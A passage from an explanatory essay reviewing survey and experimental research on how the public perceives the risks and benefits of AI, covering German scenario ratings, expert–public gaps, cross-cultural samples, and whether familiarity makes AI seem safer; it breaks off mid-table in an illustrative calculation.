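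People rated each scenario on six-point scales between two opposites, such as "low risk" and "high risk". The researchers converted the ratings to run from −100 to +100, so a risk score below zero means that people on average rated the scenario closer to low risk than to high risk. The average scenario scored +34.7 for risk (about 4.4 on the original scale of 1 to 6), −5.2 for benefit, −19.7 for value and +12.7 for likelihood. These averages are a poor guide to what Germans think of AI as a whole because they depend on the list of scenarios, which includes warfare and crime. The differences between scenarios are more informative.

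| In ten years, AI … | Risk | Benefit | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is humorous | −22.5 | −6.9 | +9.6 |
| creates valuable works of art | −11.2 | −37.6 | −16.0 |
| serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | −5.9 | +25.9 | +18.1 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | +2.3 | +29.4 | +17.6 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +20.9 | +32.3 | +16.0 |
| drives cars independently | +36.1 | +22.3 | +3.6 |
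| destroys humanity | +42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| decides on medical treatments | +45.9 | +5.8 | −15.1 |
| makes political decisions | +62.8 | −31.3 | −50.2 |
| is misused by criminals | +68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |

Of the 71 scenarios, people rated only the top three in the table as safe rather than risky. They saw humorous AI as harmless and roughly neutral in usefulness. They also saw AI art as safe, but rated it the second most useless scenario, after AI that "decides about our death". So a use of AI can seem safe without seeming useful. This fits the replication by Efendić's team, in which people who read that a technology had few benefits did not rate it as riskier.

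People rated 30 of the 71 scenarios as useful. Of those 30, they rated only the conversation partner in elderly care as safe and the other 29 as risky.

Medical diagnosis is the most important of these, because people rated it the most useful scenario of all. Its risk rating of +20.9 is well below the average of +34.7, but it is still on the risky side. The same is true of the useful scenarios as a group: their average risk was +26, against +41 for the other 41 scenarios. Fitting a straight line to the 71 pairs of average ratings gives roughly

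risk = 32 − 0.5 × benefit

so ten more points of benefit go with about five fewer points of risk. On this line a scenario would need a benefit rating above +60 before its predicted risk fell to zero, and the highest rating that any scenario received was +32.3. Useful AI therefore seems less risky to Germans, but very little of it seems safe.

Even scenarios that describe only a good result have this problem. People gave "improves our health" a risk rating of +5.2, "raises our standard of living" +18.1 and "creates many jobs" +29.0. It's hard to see how a higher standard of living could be risky, so respondents were probably rating the involvement of AI as well as the result.

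The item on the list closest to a chatbot is the helper with one's own tasks. Its risk rating of +2.3 is 32 points below the average, which is the best evidence in the study that familiar, useful AI seems low-risk. But +2.3 is a neutral rating, and people were rating a future helper rather than the product on their phones.

### Diagnosing and deciding

Usefulness leaves much of the pattern unexplained, and the table suggests that whether AI makes decisions about people may also matter. Choosing a treatment is rated 25 points riskier than diagnosing the illness and almost 27 points less beneficial, although the two are neighbouring steps in the same job. Many of the riskiest scenarios involve AI making decisions about people, including judging legal cases (+64.6), making political decisions (+62.8), and hiring, promoting and dismissing staff (+58.0). Surveillance of private life (+67.1) is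 also near the top.

Lack of control is part of the dread factor, so the dread factor would predict this. Survey respondents also chose, from a set of answers, what AI governance should focus on above all. Human control and supervision got 45.3%, transparency came second with 13.0%, and robustness and security got 4.7%. However, nobody rated the scenarios for control or dread, so the link is inferred from which scenarios scored high.

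People can also approve of AI that they consider risky. The average value rating of a scenario follows very closely from its other ratings:

value = 1 + 0.71 × benefit − 0.50 × risk

The formula predicts a value of about +14 for medical diagnosis, and the actual figure was +16. It accounts for 96% of the variance in value across the scenarios. A point of benefit offsets about 1.4 points of risk, so a use of AI can earn a positive rating without seeming safe. People rated 16 of the 71 scenarios as positive overall, and 14 of those were on the risky side. They saw self-driving cars, for example, as slightly riskier than average but still rated them slightly positive. Someone who sees AI this way resembles the "trade-off" people in the Tiemanns' analysis.

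### How strong the relation is

Across the 71 scenarios, average risk and average benefit correlated at −0.524. Across the 1,100 people, using each person's average over the 15 scenarios they saw, the correlation was −0.639. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one rating that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. So benefit ratings account for about 27% of the differences in risk between scenarios and about 41% of the differences in risk between people. (To "account for" variance is a statistical relation and does not imply a cause.)

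The correlation across scenarios depends on which scenarios the researchers included. Dropping AI art strengthens it from −0.52 to −0.62, and dropping humorous AI as well brings it to −0.67. Brauner and colleagues warn that their choice of topics may have produced spurious correlations.

The German correlation across people matters more for the argument. It is much stronger than the −0.12 that Finucane's team found without a time limit, but the two are not quite comparable. The −0.12 is an average of correlations for single technologies. The German figure uses one average rating per person, and averaging partly cancels out careless answers, which alone would make the correlation look stronger.

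Chance adds a little more difference between respondents. Someone randomly assigned to rate warfare, crime and surveillance would report high risk and low benefit, while someone assigned health and elderly care would report low risk and high benefit, even if the two had identical opinions.

Speed probably contributed too. The median participant finished the questionnaire in 9.8 minutes. It contained 75 ratings (15 scenarios with five ratings each) and several personality scales, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating. These participants were closer to the students Finucane's team put under time pressure, for whom the correlation was −0.37. The German team say their method captures quick, heuristic evaluations and not careful assessments. Pollsters may also get quick reactions, so this does not make the result irrelevant to politics.

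It's also unclear what people who see little risk and much benefit have in common. They may like AI, as the affect heuristic suggests, or they may be comfortable with technology in general. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which groups Americans by how they see AI's risks and benefits, starts from the observation that people who find one kind of technology threatening tend to be apprehensive about others. In the German data, age, gender and readiness for technology and for AI together account for only 6% of the differences in perceived risk. Perceived benefit therefore predicts perceived risk far better than these traits do, although two quick ratings of the same scenario would be expected to correlate more strongly than a rating and a personality scale.

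### What people meant by "risk"

The German team also asked how harmful each scenario would be for society, but dropped those answers from the analysis because they correlated at 0.928 with the ratings of personal risk. People may see a danger to society as a danger to themselves. Or respondents may have paid little attention to the difference and given both questions the same general verdict, in which case "risky" may have meant little more than "bad".

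Some individual ratings are strange under either reading. AI that "destroys humanity" was rated +42.3 for risk, lower than AI that "independently writes news" (+50.3). "Threatens my professional future" was rated +15.1, among the least risky scenarios on the list, although it describes a threat. More than a fifth of the sample were retired, which helps explain the rating for professional future but not the one for destroying humanity.

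People's risk ratings may partly reflect how likely they thought a scenario was. They considered it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity (−19.8) or threaten their own careers (−17.8), and a disaster people don't expect may not feel very risky. But this can't be a general rule, because likelihood and risk ratings were almost unrelated across the 71 scenarios (a correlation of 0.15, not significant).

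The risk column does not rank scenarios by how much harm they would do. When people in a survey say they worry more about automated news than about human extinction, their answers may reflect how vivid and plausible each scenario seems.

One problem is that the list mixes applications with consequences, so the wording of many items already states the harm or benefit. The survey in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) separates the two. Participants rate their concern about 12 named kinds of risk, such as ethical problems. They also rate ten concrete applications, such as hiring platforms and smart homes, for risk and for their own willingness to adopt them. The descriptions of these applications do not name any danger, so researchers can see whether people recognise a risk that nobody has pointed out.

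### The same scenarios for AI researchers

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, gave the 71 scenarios to 119 academic AI researchers and compared their responses with those of the German public. The researchers, most of whom worked in Germany, had a median of five years' experience in AI, and 62 of them rated themselves as "well-informed" at best or as having basic knowledge. The team recruited them through its own contacts and by emailing people who had recently published papers.

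The experts saw less risk than the public (an average of +19.3) and more benefit (+15.3). They rated 18 scenarios as safe, including self-driving cars (−11.1, against the public's +36.1) and the helper with everyday tasks (−34.5). The public rated three as safe. Even the experts rated medical diagnosis as slightly risky (+4.9), though they also rated it as beneficial (+54.3).

The experts didn't rate every use of AI as less risky than the public did. They saw more risk than the public in AI that writes scientific articles (+42.0 against +33.6) and rated it as useless (−19.8), while the public thought it slightly useful. Writing scientific articles is part of the experts' own job. About 25 experts rated each scenario, so the figures for single scenarios are rough.

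The correlations are the most interesting part of the comparison:

| Group | Average risk | Average benefit | Risk–benefit correlation across people | Same, across scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German public (1,100) | +34.7 | −5.2 | −0.639 | −0.524 |
| AI researchers (119) | +19.3 | +15.3 | −0.295 | −0.534 |
| German convenience sample (52) | +18.4 | +7.1 | −0.342 | – |
| Chinese convenience sample (60) | +3.5 | +21.5 | −0.496 | – |

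Experts and the public both consider the more useful scenarios less risky, and to practically the same degree. They may be right, since an AI that spies on people's private lives probably does more harm and less good than one that reads X-rays.

Across people, benefit ratings account for only 9% of the differences in perceived risk among experts, compared with 41% among the public. Experts who find AI very useful are therefore only slightly less worried than those who don't, while in the general public, those who find it useful and those who worry about it are largely different people. The sample of experts is small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between benefit and risk ratings is −0.45 to −0.12 for experts and −0.67 to −0.60 for the public.

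The affect heuristic offers a natural explanation. People who know a lot about a subject have more to go on than a general feeling, so their two ratings can vary more independently. In the small model of liking, experts have larger e and u. This would also explain why students who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test had weaker inverse relations. Brauner and colleagues suggest a slightly different mechanism, in which people bring the two ratings into line because they find it uncomfortable to see something as both good and dangerous. These data do not directly support either account. Experts may also differ less in how much they like AI, because they chose to work on it, and a narrower range of opinion tends to weaken a correlation.

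The lesson for oversight is that a person can find AI highly useful without finding it safe, and that experts who work on AI come closer to doing this than the public does. Experts also gave risk less weight when judging a scenario's overall value. They weighted benefit about three times as heavily as risk, while the public weighted it about twice as heavily.

### Germany and China

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey with 52 people from Germany and 60 from China. The Chinese participants saw much less risk than the Germans (+3.5 against +18.4) and more benefit (+21.5 against +7.1). Their overall rating was positive (+19.7), while the German one was negative (−11.9). The inverse relation across people appeared in both groups, with correlations of −0.496 among the Chinese participants and −0.342 among the Germans, though the German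 correlation was just short of statistical significance.

The samples are too unusual to show that this is a difference between two cultures. The team recruited participants through friends, colleagues and relatives. Their median ages were 28 and 25, most had a degree, and the Chinese group had far more women. The young Germans in this study scored +18.4 for risk, while the representative sample of Germans in the large survey scored +34.7. That 16-point gap between two German samples is about as large as the 15-point gap between the German and Chinese samples, so the kind of person in a sample can matter as much as the country.

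Differences on single scenarios are even less reliable, because only about a dozen people in each group rated each one. For instance, the Chinese participants thought it very useful for AI to decide who gets a loan (+62.5), while the German participants did not (−21.2). That gap could reflect different experience with banks or the opinions of a few unusual people.

The comparison does support the view that the inverse relation isn't limited to a pessimistic public, since it also appears in a group that sees almost no net risk in AI.

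### Applications people already know

The scenarios describe the future, and people may judge the AI they already use differently. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024) studied existing applications. They asked 224 Italian students which of 95 applications they had heard of and knew to be based on AI. They selected from the best-known, including voice assistants, automatic translators and targeted advertising, and added seven they considered important, such as assisted surgery and the selection of job applicants. Then 399 American and British adults each rated about half of the 25 applications, answering three questions about risk (including risks to privacy and to society) and three about value to society.

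Across the 25 applications, risk and value correlated at −0.57, close to the German figure for imagined scenarios, so the relation also holds for products on the market.

In an earlier survey by the same team, 291 people, mostly young Europeans, answered the questions about AI in general. The correlation between perceived value and perceived risk across people was −0.31, so perceived value accounted for about 10% of the differences in perceived risk. The German figure was much higher, at 41%, perhaps because each person's answers were averaged over 15 scenarios, while people in the earlier survey gave only one set of answers. This suggests that the German correlation of −0.639 is near the top of the range for AI, and that a typical survey with one or two questions would find a weaker correlation.

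The ratings of individual applications are hard to trust. On the published map, people rated medical diagnosis, assisted surgery and drug combination the riskiest uses of AI, and rated automatic translators much higher on risk than on value. They rated chatbots for political propaganda both the most valuable and the least risky. The German public, by contrast, considered medical diagnosis the most useful scenario. Gabbiadini's team offer explanations, including that patients miss human contact and that people don't understand how propaganda bots work. But the whole pattern would make sense if the "risk" and "value" labels had been switched at some stage, which may well have happened. Switching them would not change the correlation of −0.57.

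### AI on the map of dread and the unknown

None of these surveys used the nine scales of the psychometric paradigm, so they can't show where AI belongs on the map of dread and the unknown. *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) did use them. In April 2025, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology (IT), rated the overall risk of seven digital hazards from 1 to 7, then rated each hazard on five scales for dread and four for the unknown. The researchers defined generative AI as software that creates text, images or video, and named ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DALL·E as examples.

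| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown | Correlation of risk with dread, across people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 | 0.30 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 | 0.40 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 | 0.32 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 | 0.44 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 | 0.26 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 | 0.47 |
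| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 | 0.42 |

Of the seven hazards, generative AI was by far the most unknown, yet people rated only ordinary browsing as less risky. They dreaded generative AI about as much as the theft of login details but scored it 2.4 points lower for risk. Carbone and colleagues place it in the upper right of their map, the region of high dread and high unknown risk where nuclear power started. That position fits the opposite prediction, that the public will see AI as high-risk.

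Generative AI ranked fourth of seven on dread, and its score of 4.39 is only a little above the middle of the scale. Its upper-right position depends on what else was rated, and the list included no nuclear reactors or handguns. On a map of ordinary hazards, the same ratings might put generative AI some distance to the left of nuclear power.

These workers may have rated generative AI as low-risk because they found it useful, which would fit the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. They all used digital tools at work, and browsing, the other hazard on the list that is mainly a useful tool, also got a low rating. However, the researchers did not ask about benefits. A simpler possible explanation is that the seven items mixed harms with technologies. Identity theft and malware are harms by definition, so anyone will call them risky, whereas generative AI may or may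 not cause harm.

The last column is more useful here because it compares people's views of a single hazard. People who dreaded generative AI more also thought it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the strongest for any of the seven hazards. That is roughly double the 0.24 that Slovic and colleagues found for nuclear power in a similar comparison. How *unknown* people found generative AI had no relation to how risky they thought it was (−0.05). For malware, phishing and the theft of login details, people who found the hazard less familiar if anything thought it a little less risky.

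This agrees with the older studies, in which dread predicted perceived risk well, while unfamiliarity predicted it poorly or in the opposite direction. If this holds more widely, explaining to people how chatbots work would make them feel better informed but not much safer. Their perception of risk would change if AI seemed more or less controllable, terrifying or deadly.

Workers who knew computers well also saw the risks of generative AI as relatively unknown. The researchers sorted the workers into four profiles. The group with the highest self-rated expertise, four-fifths of whom worked in IT, scored between 2.0 and 2.9 on the unknown scales for the six other hazards but 4.1 for generative AI. The profiles overlap considerably, so they are better read as tendencies than as distinct kinds of people. Part of the reason for the higher score may be that the workers were judging whether *experts*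 understand the risk, and someone who knows the field may have good grounds to doubt that they do.

### A message about skin cancer screening

All of these findings are correlations, so they can't show whether information about AI's risks changes how useful it seems, or the reverse. Tong and Sopory (2019), in *Does integral affect influence intentions to use artificial intelligence*, tested this in an experiment about an autonomous AI system that screens people for skin cancer. They randomly assigned 273 people to messages that described either its risks or its benefits as high, low or uncertain, with about 45 people per type of message. They then measured perceived risk, perceived benefit, positive and negative feelings towards the AI, and willingness to use it.

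The design improves on those of Finucane and Efendić by measuring feeling instead of inferring it. Tong and Sopory also distinguished *integral* affect (feeling about the thing itself) from *incidental* affect (a mood that comes from elsewhere) and controlled for the latter.

People who read that the AI's risk was uncertain felt more negatively and less positively about it than people who read that the risk was low. They also rated its risks higher and its benefits lower, although the message was about risk. At least for this application, information about risk affects perceived benefit, and feelings shift as the affect heuristic predicts.

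The risk messages changed people's willingness to use the system by changing how they perceived it, but the benefit messages did not. Similarly, in the replication by Efendić's team, texts about benefit had less effect than texts about risk.

People with strong feelings about skin cancer did not respond differently to the messages. This is a little surprising, since someone who dreads the disease might be more impressed by a machine that detects it. But with about 45 people per message, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

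The result for uncertain risks may be the most relevant one for advanced AI. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the most capable systems are, so an accurate message would often have to say that the risk is uncertain. The classic experiments compared high risk with low risk. In this experiment, describing the risk as uncertain was enough to make people like the AI less and expect fewer benefits from it. Tong and Sopory conclude that the affect heuristic should cover uncertain risks as well.

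The experiment can't establish that participants' feelings produced their judgments, because they reported both in the same session. It also took place years before chatbots became common, and few participants are likely to have used the system in question. A message may have less effect on people who rely on AI every day, because they can weigh it against their own experience.

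## Whether getting used to AI makes it seem safer

The third step of the argument is that the AI most people know seems safe because it is useful and familiar. The evidence on usefulness supports this only modestly, since Germans rated useful AI scenarios as less risky than useless ones but rarely as safe. Familiarity might lower the perceived risk enough for AI to seem safe. People got used to lifts and microwave ovens, and they may stop worrying about chatbots in the same way.

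### Four kinds of familiarity

People can be familiar with AI because they have heard of it, understand it, use it, or have used it for a long time without coming to harm. These often go together, but psychologists have different reasons for expecting each to lower perceived risk, and some of those reasons are much better than others.

People like something a little more simply because they have encountered it before. Psychologists call this the *mere exposure effect*. According to *Now you see it, now you don't*, a study of how people choose shares, the effect is stronger when people don't remember the earlier encounters. One proposed explanation is that unfamiliar things are more likely to be dangerous, so a preference for the familiar would have helped our ancestors survive.

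Even a name that is easy to say can make something seem safer. In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, Song and Schwarz (2009) gave people the names of supposed food additives. People rated the additives with hard-to-pronounce names as more harmful, and the analysis indicated that this was because they seemed newer. In another experiment, amusement-park rides with difficult names seemed more likely to make people sick, but also more exciting. So the difficult names made the rides seem riskier in both good and bad ways, rather than just making people dislike them.

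The older ratings gave little support to the idea behind the unknown factor, that people fear what they don't know and so should see less risk in what they understand. One reason may be that feeling informed differs from being informed. Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2019) note in *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars* that people who think they know a technology well tend to see less risk and more benefit in it. Results are mixed when researchers test people's actual knowledge, which makes sense because learning the truth about a dangerous technology should make it seem more dangerous.

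Using a thing may reduce its perceived risk in other ways. Users usually choose to use it and have some control over it, and both are associated with less dread. They usually enjoy its benefits too, which may lower perceived risk through the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge risks by how one feels about something.

Using a thing without coming to harm also provides real evidence that it is safe. An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how quickly the evidence can build up. Suppose that a person starts with no idea how dangerous a thing is and that every use is alike. After n harmless uses, the estimated chance of harm at the next use is

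1 / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance that the next use will cause harm is 10% after 8 harmless uses, 1% after 98 and 0.1% after 998. Someone who uses a chatbot daily could reach 998 uses within three years.

Personal experience is a poor guide to rare harms, though. If a product causes a serious accident once in 100,000 uses, about 99% of the people who use it 1,000 times will never have one, so to them it will look as safe as a product that never fails. Yet at a billion uses a day, it would cause 10,000 accidents daily. Experience is just as poor a guide to harms that take years to appear or that fall on other people, because the product can seem harmless to its user whether or not it is dangerous.

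Harmless use should therefore reassure people most about harms that would affect them immediately, such as bad advice. Using a chatbot gives people very little information about many of the AI scenarios that Germans rated as riskiest, including misuse by criminals and surveillance of private life.

### Cigarettes and cars

Cigarettes are very familiar, yet people still fear them. Smokers' own experience is reassuring, because they can smoke many times a day for decades before they see any harm. People learned that smoking was dangerous from doctors, health warnings and the illnesses of relatives, so in this case more knowledge made a familiar product seem riskier.

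People seem to know that cars are dangerous and to drive them anyway. Raue and colleagues mention driving and drinking alcohol as dangerous activities that the public does not consider very risky, because they are familiar and people don't dread them. But in Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, better-known hazards seemed riskier, and the members of the League of Women Voters who ranked nuclear power first among 30 hazards ranked motor vehicles second.

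Familiarity may therefore make people tolerate a risk without making them think it is small. The two are easy to confuse because people keep using the technology either way. But people who tolerate the risk of cars also accept driving tests and seat-belt laws, which they would have little reason to do if they thought cars were safe.

### Does familiarity win support? The case of nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, was a good test case for the effect of familiarity because few people had heard of it in the 2000s. In polls, people who had heard of it viewed it much more favourably than those who had not. Some observers concluded that support would grow as awareness spread, an idea that *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) calls the *familiarity hypothesis*.

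Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested it on 1,862 Americans in December 2006. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. The team counted those who had heard "some" or "a lot" as familiar with it. Among people who had read only a short definition, 81% of the familiar group thought that the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 47% of the unfamiliar group. (In places the paper swaps the labels of the two groups, but its charts and its argument make clear which is which.)

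The gap of 34 percentage points is not strong evidence that familiarity reassures people, because the people familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about unrelated things, including mad cow disease, nuclear power, guns, pornography and gay marriage. Knowing about nanotechnology can't have made them calmer about mad cow disease. Some third factor probably made them less worried about risks in general and also more likely to read about new technology.

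To test the effect of information, the team gave about 350 randomly chosen participants two more paragraphs. One described possible benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments for disease, and the other possible harms, such as damage from breathing in the particles. Everyone then rated the benefits against the risks on a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning greater benefits relative to risks.

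| Group | Definition only | Definition plus benefits and risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Unfamiliar with nanotechnology | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Familiar with nanotechnology | 3.23 | 3.11 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |

Information did not change the average view of people who had been unfamiliar with nanotechnology, but it did divide people according to their values. Individualists, who dislike restraints on markets and private choices, became slightly more favourable, while communitarians, who are more suspicious of business, became slightly less so. Individualism, education, gender and race also predicted who already knew about nanotechnology. An individualistic white man with a doctorate had a 63% chance of being familiar with it, compared with 10% for an otherwise average black respondent.

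The experiment shows that a large gap between people who know a technology and people who don't can exist even when information has no effect on average. It is weaker evidence about getting used to a technology, because participants only read two paragraphs about nanotechnology in a ten-minute survey. They perhaps understood it a little better afterward, but they never used it. The shifts between individualists and communitarians were also small, and the team judged their significance with one-sided tests.

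### Shares in well-known companies

Familiarity may also change *how* people judge risk. If people rely on their feelings when they know little about something, the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit should be strongest for unfamiliar things and fade as people learn more.

Investments are a useful test because we know that assets with higher expected returns usually carry more risk, so an informed investor should rate them higher on both. Yoav Ganzach, a management researcher at Tel Aviv University, found this pattern for familiar assets, according to the 2007 review of the affect heuristic by Slovic, Finucane and others. For unfamiliar assets, people seemed to judge both risk and return from a general attitude, and rated "good" assets as high in return and low in risk.

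If the same were true of AI, familiarity would weaken the second step of the argument, because people who had got to know a chatbot could see it as both useful and dangerous.

But the inverse relation between perceived risk and return also appears with familiar assets. In *Low Risk and High Return*, Kempf, Merkle and Niessen-Ruenzi (2014) asked people how they felt about well-known, large, established firms and what risk and return they expected from the firms' shares. People who liked a firm predicted high returns and low risk, and people who disliked it predicted the reverse. This bias was smaller among people with more financial literacy and larger among people who were more confident in their ratings.

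The two results are compatible if knowing a company differs from knowing its shares, since someone can buy a firm's products for years without learning how much its share price moves. On this reading, recognition leaves the affect heuristic in place, and only knowledge of the risk itself weakens it. Most people probably know AI more as a shopper knows a brand than as an analyst knows a share. The result for confidence is also a concern, because regular users of AI may well feel sure of their opinions about it.

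People use exact information about risk when they have it, but feeling still seems to have some influence. Ganzach, Ellis and colleagues (2008), in *On the perception and operationalization of risk perception*, showed students every possible payoff and its probability for 12 investments, designed so that risk and expected return were unrelated. One group's risk ratings followed the actual spread of the payoffs (an average correlation of 0.53), but were also somewhat lower for investments with higher expected returns (−0.28). This group's average risk ratings had a weak negative correlation with another group's ratings of return, which was not significant (−0.19).

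The same paper describes earlier experiments by Ganzach in which people's ratings of risk and return were inversely related when they judged return first, but rose together when they judged risk first. Comparing correlations between perceived risk and benefit across AI surveys therefore requires knowing which question came first in each.

### People who use AI and people who don't

Reviews of research on AI agree that familiarity matters, but they give less detail about its effects. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covers 64 studies and names familiarity, trust and privacy as key influences on how risky people think AI is. It also finds a lack of systematic research on how these perceptions form. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies and compares attitudes across areas such as healthcare,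 education, security and self-driving cars. Familiarity also varies by area, since few people who chat with an AI at home have experience of one that runs a police system.

People who see less risk in AI are more willing to use it. *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?* (Schwesig, Brich and colleagues, 2023) found in two online studies, with 246 and 495 participants, that people's perception of AI's risks and opportunities predicted how likely they were to use an application. *Who is using ChatGPT and why?* (Lee, Jones-Jang and colleagues, 2024) found that people's emotions and perceptions of risk helped predict their intentions to use ChatGPT, along with how useful and easy to use they expected it to be.

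These studies measured willingness to use AI, so they can't show how much perceived risk differs between users and non-users. But they do suggest how a difference could arise before people have any experience with AI, since users will start out calmer than non-users if anxious people stay away.

Comparisons by knowledge and skill give conflicting results. Brauner and colleagues cite Crockett and others, who found that computer science students trusted AI more and saw less risk in it than the general public. They also cite Novozhilova and others, who found that people with more technological competence and familiarity with AI trusted it more. The AI researchers in the German team's own study also saw less risk than the public. All of these groups had chosen to learn about computers, much as the early followers of nanotechnology had chosen to read about it.

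Brauner's team also cite a contrary 2024 study by Lee and others, in which people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. This contradicts the "knowledge deficit" model, which holds that the public fears a new technology because it knows too little about it. People who know more may think more critically. Alternatively, people who follow politics may see more news about job losses and disinformation, and learn about ChatGPT from the same articles.

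If that is right, who learns about a technology early can skew comparisons between people who know more about it and people who know less. Knowledge will appear to lower perceived risk if the early learners are enthusiasts, and to raise it if they are worried newspaper readers. Neither comparison shows how learning more would change the average person's perception of risk.

### Vigilant trust

The largest of these studies, *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), also found that people who know more about AI see more risk in it. It used interviews held in people's homes across 31 provinces of China between October 2024 and February 2025. Its main analysis included 6,617 of the 10,294 adults who gave valid answers, leaving out people who answered "do not know" to key questions. People rated their agreement with statements about AI's benefits and risks from 1 to 7, and then rated how acceptable they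 found eleven applications, from household robots to virtual companions.

The average scores were 4.97 for benefits and 4.50 for risks, so people tended to see a fair amount of both. The researchers then estimated how each rating varied with people's knowledge of AI (as they rated it themselves) and with four kinds of trust, holding the others constant:

| | Coefficient for perceived benefits | Coefficient for perceived risks |
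| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rated AI literacy | +0.40 | +0.17 |
| General readiness to trust automated technology | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Belief that it is competent | +0.13 | not significant |
| Belief that it has the user's interests at heart | +0.03 | −0.20 |
| Belief that it keeps to principles such as honesty | +0.16 | not significant |

People who rated their knowledge of AI highly saw much more benefit in it and somewhat more risk. This contradicts an older finding that people who think they know a technology well see less risk in it. Of the four kinds of trust, only the belief that the technology has the user's interests at heart was associated with lower perceived risk.

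Perceived risk had a slightly *positive* correlation with acceptance (0.11), and perceived benefit had a stronger one (0.49). People who saw more risk were slightly more accepting of the applications that most people had heard of, but perceived risk was unrelated to acceptance of the applications that the fewest people had heard of.

The Chinese team call this combination *vigilant trust*, meaning openness to AI combined with continued attention to what could go wrong. They suggest several explanations. People who engage closely with AI may notice both its good and its bad sides. People may also weigh the benefits more than the risks when they decide whether to accept AI. And where the government promotes and regulates a technology, people may treat its risks as a normal part of progress.

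Vigilant trust is an interpretation, since the survey did not measure it directly. Part of the pattern could arise because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, which would raise their scores for literacy, benefits and risks together. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because people who agreed that AI has users' interests at heart gave lower risk ratings. The main analysis also leaves out more than a third of the respondents, many of whom were probably among those who knew least about AI.

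Still, the positive correlation is weak, with perceived risk accounting for about 1% of the differences in acceptance. The safest conclusion is that people in this sample had reasons for accepting AI other than thinking it was safe. Many were probably happy to use it, but that doesn't mean they were reassured about its risks.

### Self-driving cars

Harmless experience should be more reassuring with self-driving cars than with any other form of AI, because an accident would be immediate and obvious to the passenger. Raue and her colleagues surveyed 1,484 people when very few had any experience of self-driving cars. The researchers expected people to base their feelings about these cars on how they felt about driving an ordinary one.

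People's feelings about driving carried over to self-driving cars to some extent. Those who enjoyed driving saw more benefit in self-driving cars and trusted them more. Those who had negative feelings while driving rated self-driving cars as both riskier and more beneficial. A single good or bad feeling about the new technology can't explain that combination, but someone who finds driving stressful may well think that traffic is dangerous and also be glad to hand over the wheel. Familiarity with an old technology can therefore have mixed effects on how people see a new one.

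Experience with automated features and knowledge of self-driving cars were also associated with how people perceived the cars and whether they accepted them. Brauner's team cites a study by Robinson-Tay and Peng in which people who knew more about the cars trusted them more and therefore saw less risk. Now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in American cities, researchers can also compare riders with non-riders. If riders rated the risk lower, that would not prove much by itself, because nervous people are less likely to book a ride. Researchers could better test the effect of riding by offering free rides to randomly chosen volunteers and comparing their views with those of the other volunteers.

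### Views of AI over time

If getting used to AI made it seem safer, average views should improve as AI spreads. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a national panel of US adults, comparing their views of AI scientists with their views of climate scientists and of scientists in general. The questions covered credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit. People viewed AI scientists most negatively of the three, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences.

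The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* considers whether people viewed AI negatively only because it was so new. It reports that views did not significantly improve from 2024 to 2025, although AI became more common in everyday life, which counts against that explanation. The evidence is limited because one year is short and people were judging scientists and their work, which may differ from judging a chatbot.

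Political ideology predicted views of AI much less well than it predicted views of climate science. The split between individualists and communitarians that Kahan's team found for nanotechnology may therefore not appear for AI, at least while politicians have not made AI a partisan issue.

Nuclear power had a much longer trial, and decades of growing familiarity still left it near the top of the list for perceived risk.

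News may counteract any reassurance people get from using AI, and it also reaches people who don't use it. Brauner and colleagues describe a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo, which found that newspaper headlines about AI became more numerous and more negative after the launch of ChatGPT. People were therefore getting their first chance to use such a system while the news gave them more reasons to worry about it.

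### How users can be calmer while the public is not

Simple arithmetic explains how overall worry about AI can stay the same or rise as use spreads, even if surveys show that users are much less worried than non-users.

Suppose people's worry scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the least worried people adopt AI first. When 20% of people use AI, users score from 0 to 20 and average 10, while non-users score from 20 to 100 and average 60. When 60% use it, the averages are 30 and 80. The table shows what happens if using AI has no effect on worry and if it has a small one.

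| Situation | Users' average worry | Non-users' average worry | Everyone's average worry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% use AI, and use has no effect | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 60% use AI, and use has no effect | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| 20% use AI, and use lowers worry by 5 | 5 | 60 | 49 |
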